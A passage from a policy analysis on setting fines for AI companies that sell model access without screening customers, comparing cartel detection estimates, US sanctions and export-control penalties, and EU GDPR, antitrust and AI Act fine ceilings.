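The most common method, which Bryant and Eckard introduced in 1991, estimates the chance of detection from how long known cartels lasted. The rarer detection is, the older cartels tend to be when they are found. If cartels last ten years on average and only detection ends them, the chance of detection is about one in ten each year. Bryant and Eckard put the yearly chance in the United States at 13% to 17%. Combe, Monnier and Legal's *Cartels* found about 13% for the European Union. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín's *Probability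 of cartel detection in Spain* (2019) found 10.7%, based on 70 Spanish cartels that had lasted 9.4 years on average.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg*, used another method, from ecology. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If they mark 100 fish and five of the next 50 they catch are marked, the first catch took about a tenth of the fish in the pond, which holds roughly 1,000. Ormosi treated companies that authorities had caught more than once like marked fish that were caught again. Using a more elaborate model that allows companies to come and go, he concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. The antitrust scholars John Connor and Robert Lande put the share higher, at about 30%, according to PYMNTS's *US academics say cartel fines must quintuple to become effective*.

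Most of these figures are probably too high. The methods use only cartels that authorities eventually caught, and the duration method counts cartels that collapsed on their own as detected. García-Verdugo and colleagues therefore treat 10.7% as an upper limit, although they cite work by Harrington and Wei suggesting that studying only caught cartels can bias the estimate in either direction. Davies and Ormosi estimated that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total.

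A 13% chance of being caught each year adds up to 62% over seven years, so the yearly figure should not be used as the chance that a cartel is ever caught. The gain and the chance have to cover the same period. If a cartel earns $1 million a year for nine years and faces a 10.7% chance of being caught each year, dividing the yearly gain by the yearly chance gives a fine of about $9.3 million. Dividing all nine years' gain by the same yearly chance gives $84 million. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal* (Allain and colleagues, 2013) uses the yearly method, because a company decides again and again whether to stay in the cartel, and finds that most recent European fines were high enough to deter. Connor and Lande thought fines should be five times higher. Part of such disagreements comes from the arithmetic and has little to do with how many cartels go free.

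Cartel figures do not transfer directly to AI. Victims of price-fixing may never know that they overpaid. The victim of a ransom attack certainly knows about the attack but, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, may not know that a model was involved, or which one. It is therefore more useful to break the chance of a penalty into steps. Suppose somebody notices 95% of harmful cases, investigators identify the model in half of those, the regulator opens a case in 70% of the cases where they succeed, and it proves 60% of the cases it opens. The chance of a penalty is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 20%. For an attack that killed many people, each step would be more likely because investigators would spend far more effort on it, and the overall chance might be 60%. Since the harm is divided by this chance to set the penalty, the penalty should then be a smaller multiple of the harm. Using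 a single multiplier for all cases would make penalties too high in the worst ones.

The known AI cases have the same bias as the known cartels. Fagerland found about two dozen criminal operations because their operators had accidentally left an AI platform exposed on the internet, so more careful criminals would be missing from that list. The ecologists' method could help. If AI companies identified 200 criminal users in a year, independent researchers identified 50, and 10 people were on both lists, the companies would be catching about a fifth of criminal users. That estimate would be too high if researchers passed their findings to the companies, because the lists would then overlap more than they would by chance. It would also leave out the chance that identifying a criminal user leads to a fine for the company that sold the access.

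### How an error reaches the fine

An error in the loss or in the attributed share changes the harm-based fine in proportion, so if officials count half of the loss, the fine is half of what it should be. Officials divide by the chance of being penalised, so underestimating that chance raises the fine by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The table varies only this chance in the $2,000 example.

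| Chance that a harmful case is penalised | Fine that makes screening worthwhile | Fine that removes the profit | Fine that matches the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100,000 | $333,000 | $33 million |
| 20% | $150,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| 10% | $300,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $600,000 | $2 million | $200 million |

Overestimating the chance of a penalty makes the fine too low, and the error matters most when the true chance is small. If officials put the chance at 20% when it is really 10%, a $150,000 fine costs the company an average of $150 per unscreened sale. That is less than the $300 check, so the company keeps selling without it. A $50 million fine is also half of what it should be, but it still costs an average of $50,000 per unscreened sale, so the company screens. The company is then undercharged only for the harm that screening cannot prevent.

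When officials are unsure how likely a company is to be penalised, they should average the possible chances and then divide the harm by that average. Suppose the harm is $10 million and officials think chances of 10% and 30% are equally likely. The average chance is 20%, so the fine should be $50 million. Averaging the fines for each chance, $100 million and $33 million, would give about $67 million. That is too high, because a company facing a 20% chance on average would expect to pay $13.3 million for a $10 million harm.

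## Setting the fine as a multiple of the transaction: sanctions and export controls

Officials who enforce US sanctions and export controls avoid most of this estimation by starting from the invoice price. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies and countries. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces those on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether either set of rules covers model access is a separate question, but a legislator looking for a formula to copy will probably find these penalty rules early.

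### The legal maximum

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the most BIS can fine a seller for one violation is

the greater of $374,474 or 2 × transaction value

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, uses the same formula with a fixed sum of $377,700.

Agencies normally raise the fixed sums for inflation every year, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) confirms that this applies to both sanctions and export controls. *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, in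 the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), still listed both figures in August.

The fixed sum sets the cap for sales below $187,237 under ECRA and $188,850 under IEEPA, which are half the respective fixed sums. On a $2,000 sale, twice the price is $4,000, but the ECRA cap is 187 times the price. On a $5 million machine, the cap is twice the price, or $10 million.

A wilful violation can also be a crime. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum under ECRA as 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. IEEPA has the same prison maximum. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), Jamshid Ghomi, the head of an Iranian technology company, faces up to 20 years in prison after his arrest in June 2026 for allegedly procuring US networking and encryption equipment for customers in Iran. For expensive goods, criminal law mainly adds the risk of prison, because the maximum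 civil penalty is larger than the criminal fine. For that $5 million machine, it is ten times as large.

The sanctions regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Penalties* extends civil liability to anyone who attempts a violation, conspires to commit one or causes one. A company can also owe a civil penalty even if it did not know about the rule.

### How OFAC calculates a fine

OFAC often settles for much less than the maximum penalty. Under its enforcement guidelines, it sets the amount by first deciding whether the case was egregious and whether the company reported itself.

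The director or deputy director decides whether a case is egregious, based mostly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew what was happening. The harm to the aims of the sanctions and the company's size and experience also matter, but the guidelines give them less emphasis. A self-report counts only if the company comes forward before any government agency finds out, or at the same time. It does not count if a bank has blocked the payment and had to report it.

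These findings fix the base amount for each violation. The right-hand column applies them to 20 violations, each worth $5,000.

| Finding | Base amount per violation | 20 violations of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | $50,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-reported | A scheduled amount, up to $377,700 | $200,000 |
| Egregious, self-reported | Half the legal maximum | $3,777,000 |
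| Egregious, not self-reported | The legal maximum | $7,554,000 |

The schedule rounds the transaction value up to the next of six amounts: $1,000, $10,000, $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. A $5,000 payment counts as $10,000. For transactions of $200,000 or more, the base amount is $377,700.

OFAC then adjusts the base. It generally takes off 25% to 40% if a company that did not report itself cooperates substantially, and up to 25% for a first violation, meaning the company has had no penalty or formal finding against it in the past five years. Aggravating factors can raise the fine, but not above the legal maximum.

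The number 20 comes from a February 2026 case in which a US citizen living abroad agreed to pay $3,777,000 for helping to run four Syrian real estate companies between 2018 and 2021, when sanctions on Syria were in force. OFAC (2026) counted 20 occasions on which the person provided managerial services, such as signing financial statements and approving expenses. It found the case egregious because the person was an experienced executive who knew the companies were Syrian and stopped only after receiving a subpoena. Nobody had voluntarily reported the violations, so the base penalty was 20 × $377,700, or $7,554,000, which Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) confirms was the legal maximum.

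The settlement was exactly half the maximum. The person had a clean record, had agreed to extend the time limit for bringing the case, and had cooperated late, for which OFAC gave "highly limited" credit. Taking off 25% for the clean record and 25% for everything else would produce that figure, although OFAC did not publish the split. By coincidence, the base penalty would also have been half the maximum if the person had come forward before the subpoena.

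In the table, the largest fine is 151 times the smallest for the same 20 services at the same price. Most of that difference comes from whether OFAC judges the case egregious, which depends more on what the violator knew than on how much damage followed.

Halving the base gives a company a reason to report itself, but often a weak one. In an egregious case, a company that stays silent risks paying the full maximum, while one that reports pays about half of it for certain. Considering only the fine, reporting saves money only if the company thinks officials are more likely than not to find out. In a case that is not egregious, reporting a $5,000 violation cuts the base from $10,000 to $2,500, so reporting is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Fear of prosecution may matter more than either reduction. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year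 Update* (2026) reports that the German manufacturer Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026, and that the Justice Department declined to pursue charges, partly because the company had disclosed the violations itself.

### Expensive equipment

A fine set as a multiple of the price adjusts itself to the size of the sale. Suppose a company keeps a share *s* of the price as profit, *p* is the chance that a forbidden sale ends in a fine, and the fine is *m* times the price. The sale stops being profitable when

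*m* × *p* > *s*

When a fine is a multiple of the price, how likely it must be to make a sale unprofitable depends on the profit margin, not the size of the sale. If the fine is twice the price and the profit is half the price, the company loses money on average when the chance of being fined is above 25%, whether the sale is worth $5 million or $50 million.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid the full multiple in February 2026. It had shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished and tested them there, and sent them on without a licence to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC was on the Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Applied's trade staff had reasoned that the work in Korea was a "substantial transformation" that made the machines foreign. BIS answered that this test comes from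 customs law and does not apply under the export rules.

Bass, Berry & Sims' *Export Enforcement Update* (2026) reports 56 actual or attempted violations involving goods worth about $126 million. The penalty was $252,500,300, twice that value and the most the law allowed. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) lists 54 re-exports worth $118.45 million, but the fine is consistent with the larger total. A fixed maximum per violation would have capped the fine at $21 million, so using a multiple of the transaction value made the cap 12 times higher. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order, which it suspended on condition that the company pays the fine and completes two audits.

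BIS (2026) ranks this as its second-largest stand-alone penalty. It is also unusual because in most settlements, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, BIS asks for less than the maximum, and often much less. Exyte, a German engineering company that had reported itself, paid $1.5 million in January 2026 for the transfer of $2.85 million of goods to an SMIC subsidiary. The fine was about half the value of the goods, and the maximum was more than $5 million.

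Software can also be expensive enough for the multiple to produce a large fine. Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing chips, faced a $95 million penalty from BIS, according to Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement. Cadence admitted 61 violations, including sales to a customer that BIS said it had reason to know was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. It also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which brought the combined penalties and forfeitures to $140 million. The fixed sum for 61 violations would total about $23 million, so at least three quarters of the $95 million civil penalty must come from the multiple.

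The same thing happens in sanctions cases when payments are large. In May, OFAC (2026) announced a $275 million settlement with Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, over cargoes of gas that the company should have recognized as Iranian from warning signs. Adani had caused US banks to process 32 payments, for which the fixed sums would total $12 million.

In June 2025, OFAC imposed the maximum legal penalty on GVA Capital, a US investment firm. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025), the firm had kept managing the assets of a sanctioned Russian, Mr Kerimov, through his nephew. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$216 Million Penalty for Violating Russia Sanctions* reports that OFAC acknowledged the firm's clean record but found that the circumstances did not justify any reduction. The firm had also failed to comply with a subpoena. OFAC generally values a dealing in frozen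 property at what the property is worth, so a fund manager's maximum fine can be many times its fee. This is the closest these rules come to basing a fine on more than the price of a service.

### Cheap goods and services

In the $2,000 example, the fine must be 250 times the price to remove the profit. A multiple of two works for chip equipment partly because a regulator has a fair chance of noticing a forbidden sale. The machines are large, cross borders with customs paperwork, need servicing, and have few possible buyers. A regulator is far less likely to notice one forbidden $2,000 subscription among a million.

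Price is also a worse guide to harm for AI models than for costly machines. A machine that costs millions is usually hard to make and replace, so its price gives some idea of what a forbidden buyer gains. An AI model is expensive to train, but the company spreads that cost over all its customers, so the price each one pays gives little idea of what they could do with the model.

The fixed sum exists for these cases, and it can easily exceed the multiple. In April 2026 BIS settled with Coastal PVA Technology, which Akin's *New Updates for 15-Apr-2026* (2026) identifies as the seller of polyvinyl alcohol brushes and related products to two SMIC companies. The 18 sales were worth $400,088, or about $22,000 each. Doubling that value gives a maximum penalty of $800,176, while applying the fixed sum to each sale gives $6.7 million. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million, more than double what the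 multiple alone would have allowed.

KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) explains that BIS suspended the whole fine for a year and will waive it if the company commits no further violations, trains its staff and audits its export controls. The company had no formal compliance programme, did not know it needed a licence, and stopped selling when BIS told it.

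OFAC was much harsher on Gracetown, a New York property manager that had handled money for a company owned by the sanctioned Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Lewis Brisbois' *OFAC Assesses $7M Civil Monetary Penalty Against Property Management Company* (2025) reports a penalty of $7,139,305 for 24 payments. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes Penalty on Gracetown for Sanctions Violations* (2025) values the frozen property involved at $103,750, so the fine was about 69 times its value. Gracetown had kept handling the payments after OFAC warned it directly, and OFAC imposed the legal maximum.

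The fixed sum can therefore make the penalty for a small sale far larger than the sale itself, but both agencies mostly keep it for egregious cases. BIS has the same four categories as OFAC. In 2024 it changed its guidelines to link penalties directly to the transaction value, and *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* now sets the base penalty at no more than the price of the sale when a case is neither egregious nor self-reported. For a $5 million machine, BIS's base penalty can reach $5 million while OFAC's stops at $377,700, but BIS is more lenient than OFAC on cheap sales.

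The table applies both sets of guidelines to the $2,000 sale, as if selling to that customer broke the law. BIS's amounts are upper limits. The averages assume, as before, that the company pays once in 500 unscreened sales and that officials make no further adjustments.

| Finding | OFAC base | BIS base | Average cost per unscreened sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2 |
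| Not egregious, not self-reported | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20 (OFAC), $4 (BIS) |
| Egregious, self-reported | $188,850 | $187,237 | $378 (OFAC), $374 (BIS) |
| Egregious, not self-reported | $377,700 | $374,474 | $755 (OFAC), $749 (BIS) |

Screening costs $300 a sale, so the company would screen only if it expected officials to call the case egregious, which depends on how the agency judges its state of mind. OFAC can treat a failure to take even minimal care as reckless, and both agencies count ignored warning signs against a company, so a seller with no checks would be at some risk. A seller with weak checks might expect to pay $2,000, the same amount it would refund an unhappy customer. BIS can raise the fine above the base, as it seems to have done with the brushes if it did not consider that case egregious, but a company deciding whether to screen cannot count on that.

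The maximum fine depends on how officials count violations. If a customer pays $200 a month for a year, OFAC might count one transaction, with a maximum of $377,700, or twelve, with a maximum of $4.5 million. The Syrian case suggests that OFAC can divide a continuing service into separate violations. BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction when a case settles early.

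A large number of violations does not guarantee a large fine, though. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 Million Penalty for Years-Long Sanctions Violations* describes a US company with more than 12,000 apparent violations over more than seven years, including providing services to people in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. The legal maximum was $5.2 billion, but the company settled for about 0.2% of that, or less than $1,000 a violation. This is probably the closest case to a company selling model access to many small customers, and it shows that the legal maximum is a poor guide to the fine a seller is likely to face.

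Under OFAC's definition of transaction value, the agency may consider the benefit the sanctioned party received if the value cannot otherwise be determined. A fine based on that benefit could be large for a model that helped a criminal steal $10 million. BIS's guidelines mention only the market value of the items and the seller's own benefit. For leased items they generally use the value of the lease, which for cheap access would presumably be the subscription price. But both agencies would normally have an invoice for $2,000 and no reason to look further.

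### Raising the cap

The Commerce Department thinks the penalties are too low even for the goods they suit best. Peters told a House subcommittee on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Applied Materials settlement, that ECRA's financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per unlawful transaction that the Arms Export Control Act allows for military goods.

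The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) would raise ECRA's fixed sum from $300,000, the statutory figure before adjustment for inflation, to $1.2 million, and the multiple from two to four. Both changes would apply only to violations committed after the bill becomes law. Its sponsor, Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, wants violators to face "real, not symbolic, consequences" (Office of Rep. Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). S. 4883 (U.S. Senate, 2026), a companion bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, has the same figures.

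The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 by 44 votes to none on 22 April 2026, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*. In September, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described legislation to raise the fines as still pending. The bill seems to face no organised public opposition.

The next table applies the two increases separately to show their different effects. The largest sale roughly equals the average value of an Applied Materials violation.

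| Sale | Cap now | Only the multiple rises to four | Only the fixed sum rises to $1.2 million | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $374,474 | $374,474 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $2.25 million | $4.5 million | $9 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |

Raising the multiple does not change the cap on the $2,000 sale. Four times the price is only $8,000, and even 100 times would be too little to raise the cap. Raising the fixed sum more than triples the cap, to $1.2 million. The present cap is enough to make screening worthwhile but is below the $500,000 needed to remove the profit. The higher cap would remove the profit even if the company paid the maximum fine only once in 1,200 sales. It is still far below the $50 million that would match the harm, so it could not make the company pay for the risk that remains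 after screening.

A better chance of catching violators would also help. Peters said that illegal trade is growing faster than his office's resources. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received $44 million more for enforcement and technology protection in the 2026 budget, and that it has asked for a further increase that would more than double its enforcement team. If the added funding doubled the chance of a penalty in the example to one sale in 250, the current maximum penalty would cost the company an average of about $1,500 per unscreened sale, more than the $1,000 profit.

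Higher fines do little to deter violators who do not know the rules. CSIS notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. The brush maker stopped selling once BIS told it about the licence requirement, so a letter in 2021 might have prevented more violations than a higher cap.

The bills would also not change BIS's guidelines. The base penalty for a violation that is neither egregious nor self-reported would still be the price of the sale, so a careless $2,000 sale would have a base of $2,000 under a $1.2 million cap. BIS could change this without Congress by adopting a schedule like OFAC's with a much higher bottom step. For the company in the example, that step would have to exceed the $150,000 at which screening becomes worthwhile, which the present cap already allows.

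## Setting the fine as a share of revenue: data protection, antitrust and the EU AI Act

When setting fines, European regulators usually start from the whole company's revenue, which European law calls turnover, not from the price of the sale that broke the rule. The laws set a maximum fine, such as 4% of a year's worldwide turnover, and regulators decide the amount up to that limit. Most fines are far below the maximum, though news reports tend to quote it.

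### The ceilings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets two ceilings on fines. For failures such as poor data security or reporting a breach late, a regulator can fine a company up to 2% of its turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. For breaking the law's basic principles, ignoring people's rights over their data or sending data abroad unlawfully, the ceiling is 4% or €20 million, again whichever is higher. In antitrust cases, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, with no fixed sum as an alternative.

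The EU AI Act has a separate ceiling on fines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the European Commission has to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies if a company withholds information or refuses to let the Commission test its model.

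| Law | Turnover of €10 million | Turnover of €1 billion | Turnover of €50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, lower tier | €10 million | €20 million | €1 billion |
| GDPR, upper tier | €20 million | €40 million | €2 billion |
| Antitrust | €1 million | €100 million | €5 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million | €30 million | €1.5 billion |

In both the GDPR and the AI Act, percentage caps replace the fixed sums at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling is the same for every company, so a firm with €10 million of turnover could in theory owe one and a half times its annual revenue under the AI Act.

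Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would be more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of the largest platforms and caps fines at 10% of turnover, or more than €30 billion for Alphabet. The fine was about 0.3% of turnover, but President Trump still threatened tariffs over it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines in small cases can be tiny. K&L Gates (2025) reports a fine of €172,000 for an incomplete answer in an investigation of artificial turf makers, where the ceiling was 1% of turnover.

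Percentage ceilings on fines are still spreading. In November 2026 the Commission proposed giving itself the power to fine companies up to 6% of turnover for unfair online practices such as subscription traps, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

### Building an antitrust fine from sales

The Commission has published a method for antitrust fines since 1998. The first version started from lump sums, and the 2006 guidelines replaced them with a share of the company's sales in the affected market, as an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, *Rough justice?*, explains. The Commission first works out a basic amount and then adjusts it. If *s* is a year of affected sales, *g* a percentage for gravity, *t* the number of years and *e* an "entry fee" for having taken part at all, then

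basic amount = *s* × *g* × *t* + *s* × *e*

The gravity percentage can go up to 30%, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (2006), and cartels are near the top of the range. The entry fee is 15% to 25% of a year's sales, so even a cartel that lasts a few weeks risks a sizeable fine.

The Commission can then raise the amount by up to 100% for each earlier infringement. It can add an increase for deterrence if the company is very large compared with its sales in the affected market, and can raise the fine again if it can show that the company gained more than the fine. Finally, it applies the 10% ceiling.

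Suppose a company sells €200 million a year of the affected product, breaks the rules for five years, and gets a gravity percentage of 20% and an entry fee of 20%. The basic amount is €240 million, including a €40 million entry fee. If the Commission adds half for an earlier infringement, the fine reaches €360 million. A company with a total turnover of €10 billion would pay all of that, and perhaps more for deterrence. A company with a total turnover of €2 billion would pay €200 million, because the fine is capped at 10% of total turnover.

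In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in online advertising. According to the Commission's explanation in EU Reporter's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, it calculated the basic amount from the European turnover of AdX, Google's exchange for selling advertising space. It then considered gravity and duration and, according to PPC Land's *European Commission imposes €2.95 billion fine on Google for ad tech abuse*, Google's earlier violations. The Commission did not announce the percentage or the sales figure, but it found that the abuse had gone on since at least 2014, so *t* was about 11. If it used a gravity percentage of 10% and added nothing else, AdX's yearly European sales were about €2.7 billion. If it added an increase for repeat offending, the sales were lower. Either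 way, the fine was probably larger than AdX's yearly European sales, and less than a tenth of the 10% ceiling for Alphabet.

The formula has held up fairly well in court. The courts upheld about €37 billion of the more than €42 billion in antitrust fines that the Commission imposed between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). These figures don't show how much of the fines companies actually paid.

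The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, the law that contains the 10% ceiling. Its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* lists a public consultation that ended in October 2025 and a workshop that December. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the proposal would cover the law behind the authorities' fining powers. The Commission does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026, and the 2006 guidelines still apply.

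### Building a data protection fine from the ceiling

National regulators enforce the GDPR, and until recently they calculated fines in very different ways. The European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, adopted common guidelines on calculating fines in 2023. Under these, a regulator

1. identifies the conduct and the rules it broke;
2. picks a starting amount, based on which ceiling applies, how serious the breach was and how large the company is;
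3. raises or lowers it for aggravating and mitigating factors;
4. checks it against the ceiling;
5. checks that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

The second step, which sets the starting amount, has the most effect on the size of the fine. The starting amount is up to 10% of the ceiling for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium seriousness and 20% to 100% for high seriousness. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion and a 4% ceiling of €2 billion, the starting amount for a highly serious breach is between €400 million and €2 billion. Small companies get large discounts. If a company's turnover is no more than €2 million, the regulator can cut the starting amount to as little as 0.2% of the figure it would otherwise use, which greatly reduces the effect of the €20 million alternative ceiling.

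In antitrust, the Commission calculates the fine from sales, and the ceiling matters only if the fine reaches it. Under the GDPR, regulators express the seriousness of a breach as a percentage of the ceiling, so doubling a large company's turnover doubles the fine for the same conduct. Regulators consider how many people were affected and what damage they suffered, but mainly to choose a point within the range.

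In May 2025 the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for unlawfully sending European users' data to China and €45 million for not properly telling users about it. Press reports put the 2024 revenue of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, at about $155 billion (€143 billion), which would make the 4% ceiling about €5.7 billion. The larger fine was roughly 8% of that ceiling, in the band for breaches of low seriousness, although the regulator may have used a different turnover figure or reduced the fine.

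The same regulator's 2023 case against Meta, over sending Facebook data to the United States, shows how much the choice of band matters. The Irish regulator had not planned to fine Meta. The Board overruled it and told it to set the fine's starting amount between 20% and 100% of the ceiling of about €4.4 billion. The final fine was €1.2 billion, or 27% of the ceiling.

In a 2025 case about ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, the EU's top court held that the maximum GDPR fine for a company in a corporate group depends on the whole group's turnover. This matters for AI because, without such a rule, a large company could limit its fines by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with almost no revenue. The EU has also agreed new GDPR enforcement rules, and the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution of 21 October 2025* (2026) records that the Commission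 accepted all of Parliament's amendments. The rules deal with procedure and do not change how fines are calculated.

### The AI Act has a ceiling but no formula

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It does not seem to have fined any provider yet.

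Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to act proportionately, and to take account of any commitments the company has made, including under the voluntary code of practice. It sets no gravity percentage, entry fee or seriousness band. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for these cases, covers deadlines, access to documents and the right to reply, but also gives no method of calculation. A company can therefore work out its maximum fine but has little basis for predicting the actual amount. As the first section explained, deterrence depends on what a company expects, so the Commission would probably gain from publishing a method before it imposes its first fine.

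Products such as chatbots have their own rules. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission sole power to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems within the largest online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, says the new powers include fines and a daily penalty of 5%, presumably of average daily turnover, as in the EU's law on online platforms. A daily penalty keeps growing until the company complies, rather than punishing past conduct as a fine does, so officials do not need to estimate the gain or the harm.

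### What 3% can and cannot deter

Revenue is a practical base for penalties. Auditors check it, and a company that understates it to reduce a fine risks a more serious case for misleading its shareholders. A fine set as a percentage of revenue also keeps up with inflation without official action, unlike the fixed US sums that stayed at their 2025 level. Regulators also have a figure to work from on the first day of a case, before anyone knows how much harm there was.

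It can be hard to decide which revenue a fine should be based on. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, mention a British case in which a tribunal substantially cut the fines on a cartel of recruitment agencies because the regulator had used the wrong measure of their sales. The same dispute could arise when a cloud company resells access to another company's model and keeps only a commission.

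The bigger problem is that the percentage isn't tied to what the company gains by breaking the rule. The company that sells access for $2,000 saves $300, or 15% of the price, by not screening. If it sells nothing else and screens nobody for a year, it saves 15% of its annual revenue, and a fine of 3% would not take that back even if the company were certain to pay it. A second year of selling without screening would double the saving but not the maximum fine.

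Let *a* be the share of the company's worldwide revenue that comes from the unscreened sales, *t* the years it goes on and *P* the chance that the Commission finds the breach and imposes the full 3%. The fine makes screening worthwhile only if

3% × *P* > 15% × *a* × *t*

If detection is certain and the breach lasts one year, *a* must be below 20% for the 3% ceiling to exceed the saving. A global company could meet this condition, because European law normally covers only sales in Europe. If Europe accounts for 10% of its sales and it can screen Europeans separately, the expected fine at the 3% ceiling exceeds a year's saving when the chance of a fine is above 50%. The 3% ceiling can be enough largely because it applies to worldwide turnover. A regulator that could count only its own country's sales would need a far higher percentage to have the same effect.

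The fixed sum of €15 million exceeds a full year's saving for a small company with less than €100 million in revenue, even if all its sales are unscreened. A company with €500 million in revenue would save €75 million, while its maximum fine would still be €15 million. For a company that sells only AI, the saving remains above the maximum fine at any higher revenue.

These calculations leave out the Commission's other powers. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can order interim measures before a case formally opens if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A company that would lose a tenth of its sales by leaving Europe has more to fear from a withdrawal than from a 3% fine. However, the Act does not explicitly require companies to screen customers. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission would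 have to argue that selling without checks breaches that duty.

A maximum fine set as a percentage of revenue also does not depend on the size of the harm. Two companies might sell models that are equally good at helping somebody make a virus, one to ten million subscribers and the other to a few hundred biotechnology firms. The second company might be more dangerous if its model has fewer safeguards, but its maximum fine would be a small fraction of the first company's. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would face a maximum fine of €15 million, or 1.5% of the $1 billion loss that the California and New York laws treat as catastrophic.

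### Three distortions

Bageri and colleagues argue that revenue is the wrong base even in antitrust, where regulators have used it longest.

The economists first object to ceilings based on total revenue. When the ceiling binds, a company that operates in many markets pays more than one that operates only in the market where it broke the rules. Under the AI Act, the ceiling could be €30 million for a developer with €1 billion in model sales and no other business, but €9 billion for a conglomerate with the same model sales and €300 billion in total turnover. The economists doubt that many companies choose their markets with fines in mind, but they see no reason to risk encouraging it.

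The other two distortions come from basing the fine itself on affected sales. A fine on profit leaves a cartel's best price unchanged, because the price that earns the most before the fine also earns the most after it. A fine on sales acts like a sales tax. If *c* is the cost of making one more unit, *β* the chance of a fine and *φ* the share of revenue it takes, the cartel sets its price as though each unit cost

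*c* ÷ (1 − *β* × *φ*)

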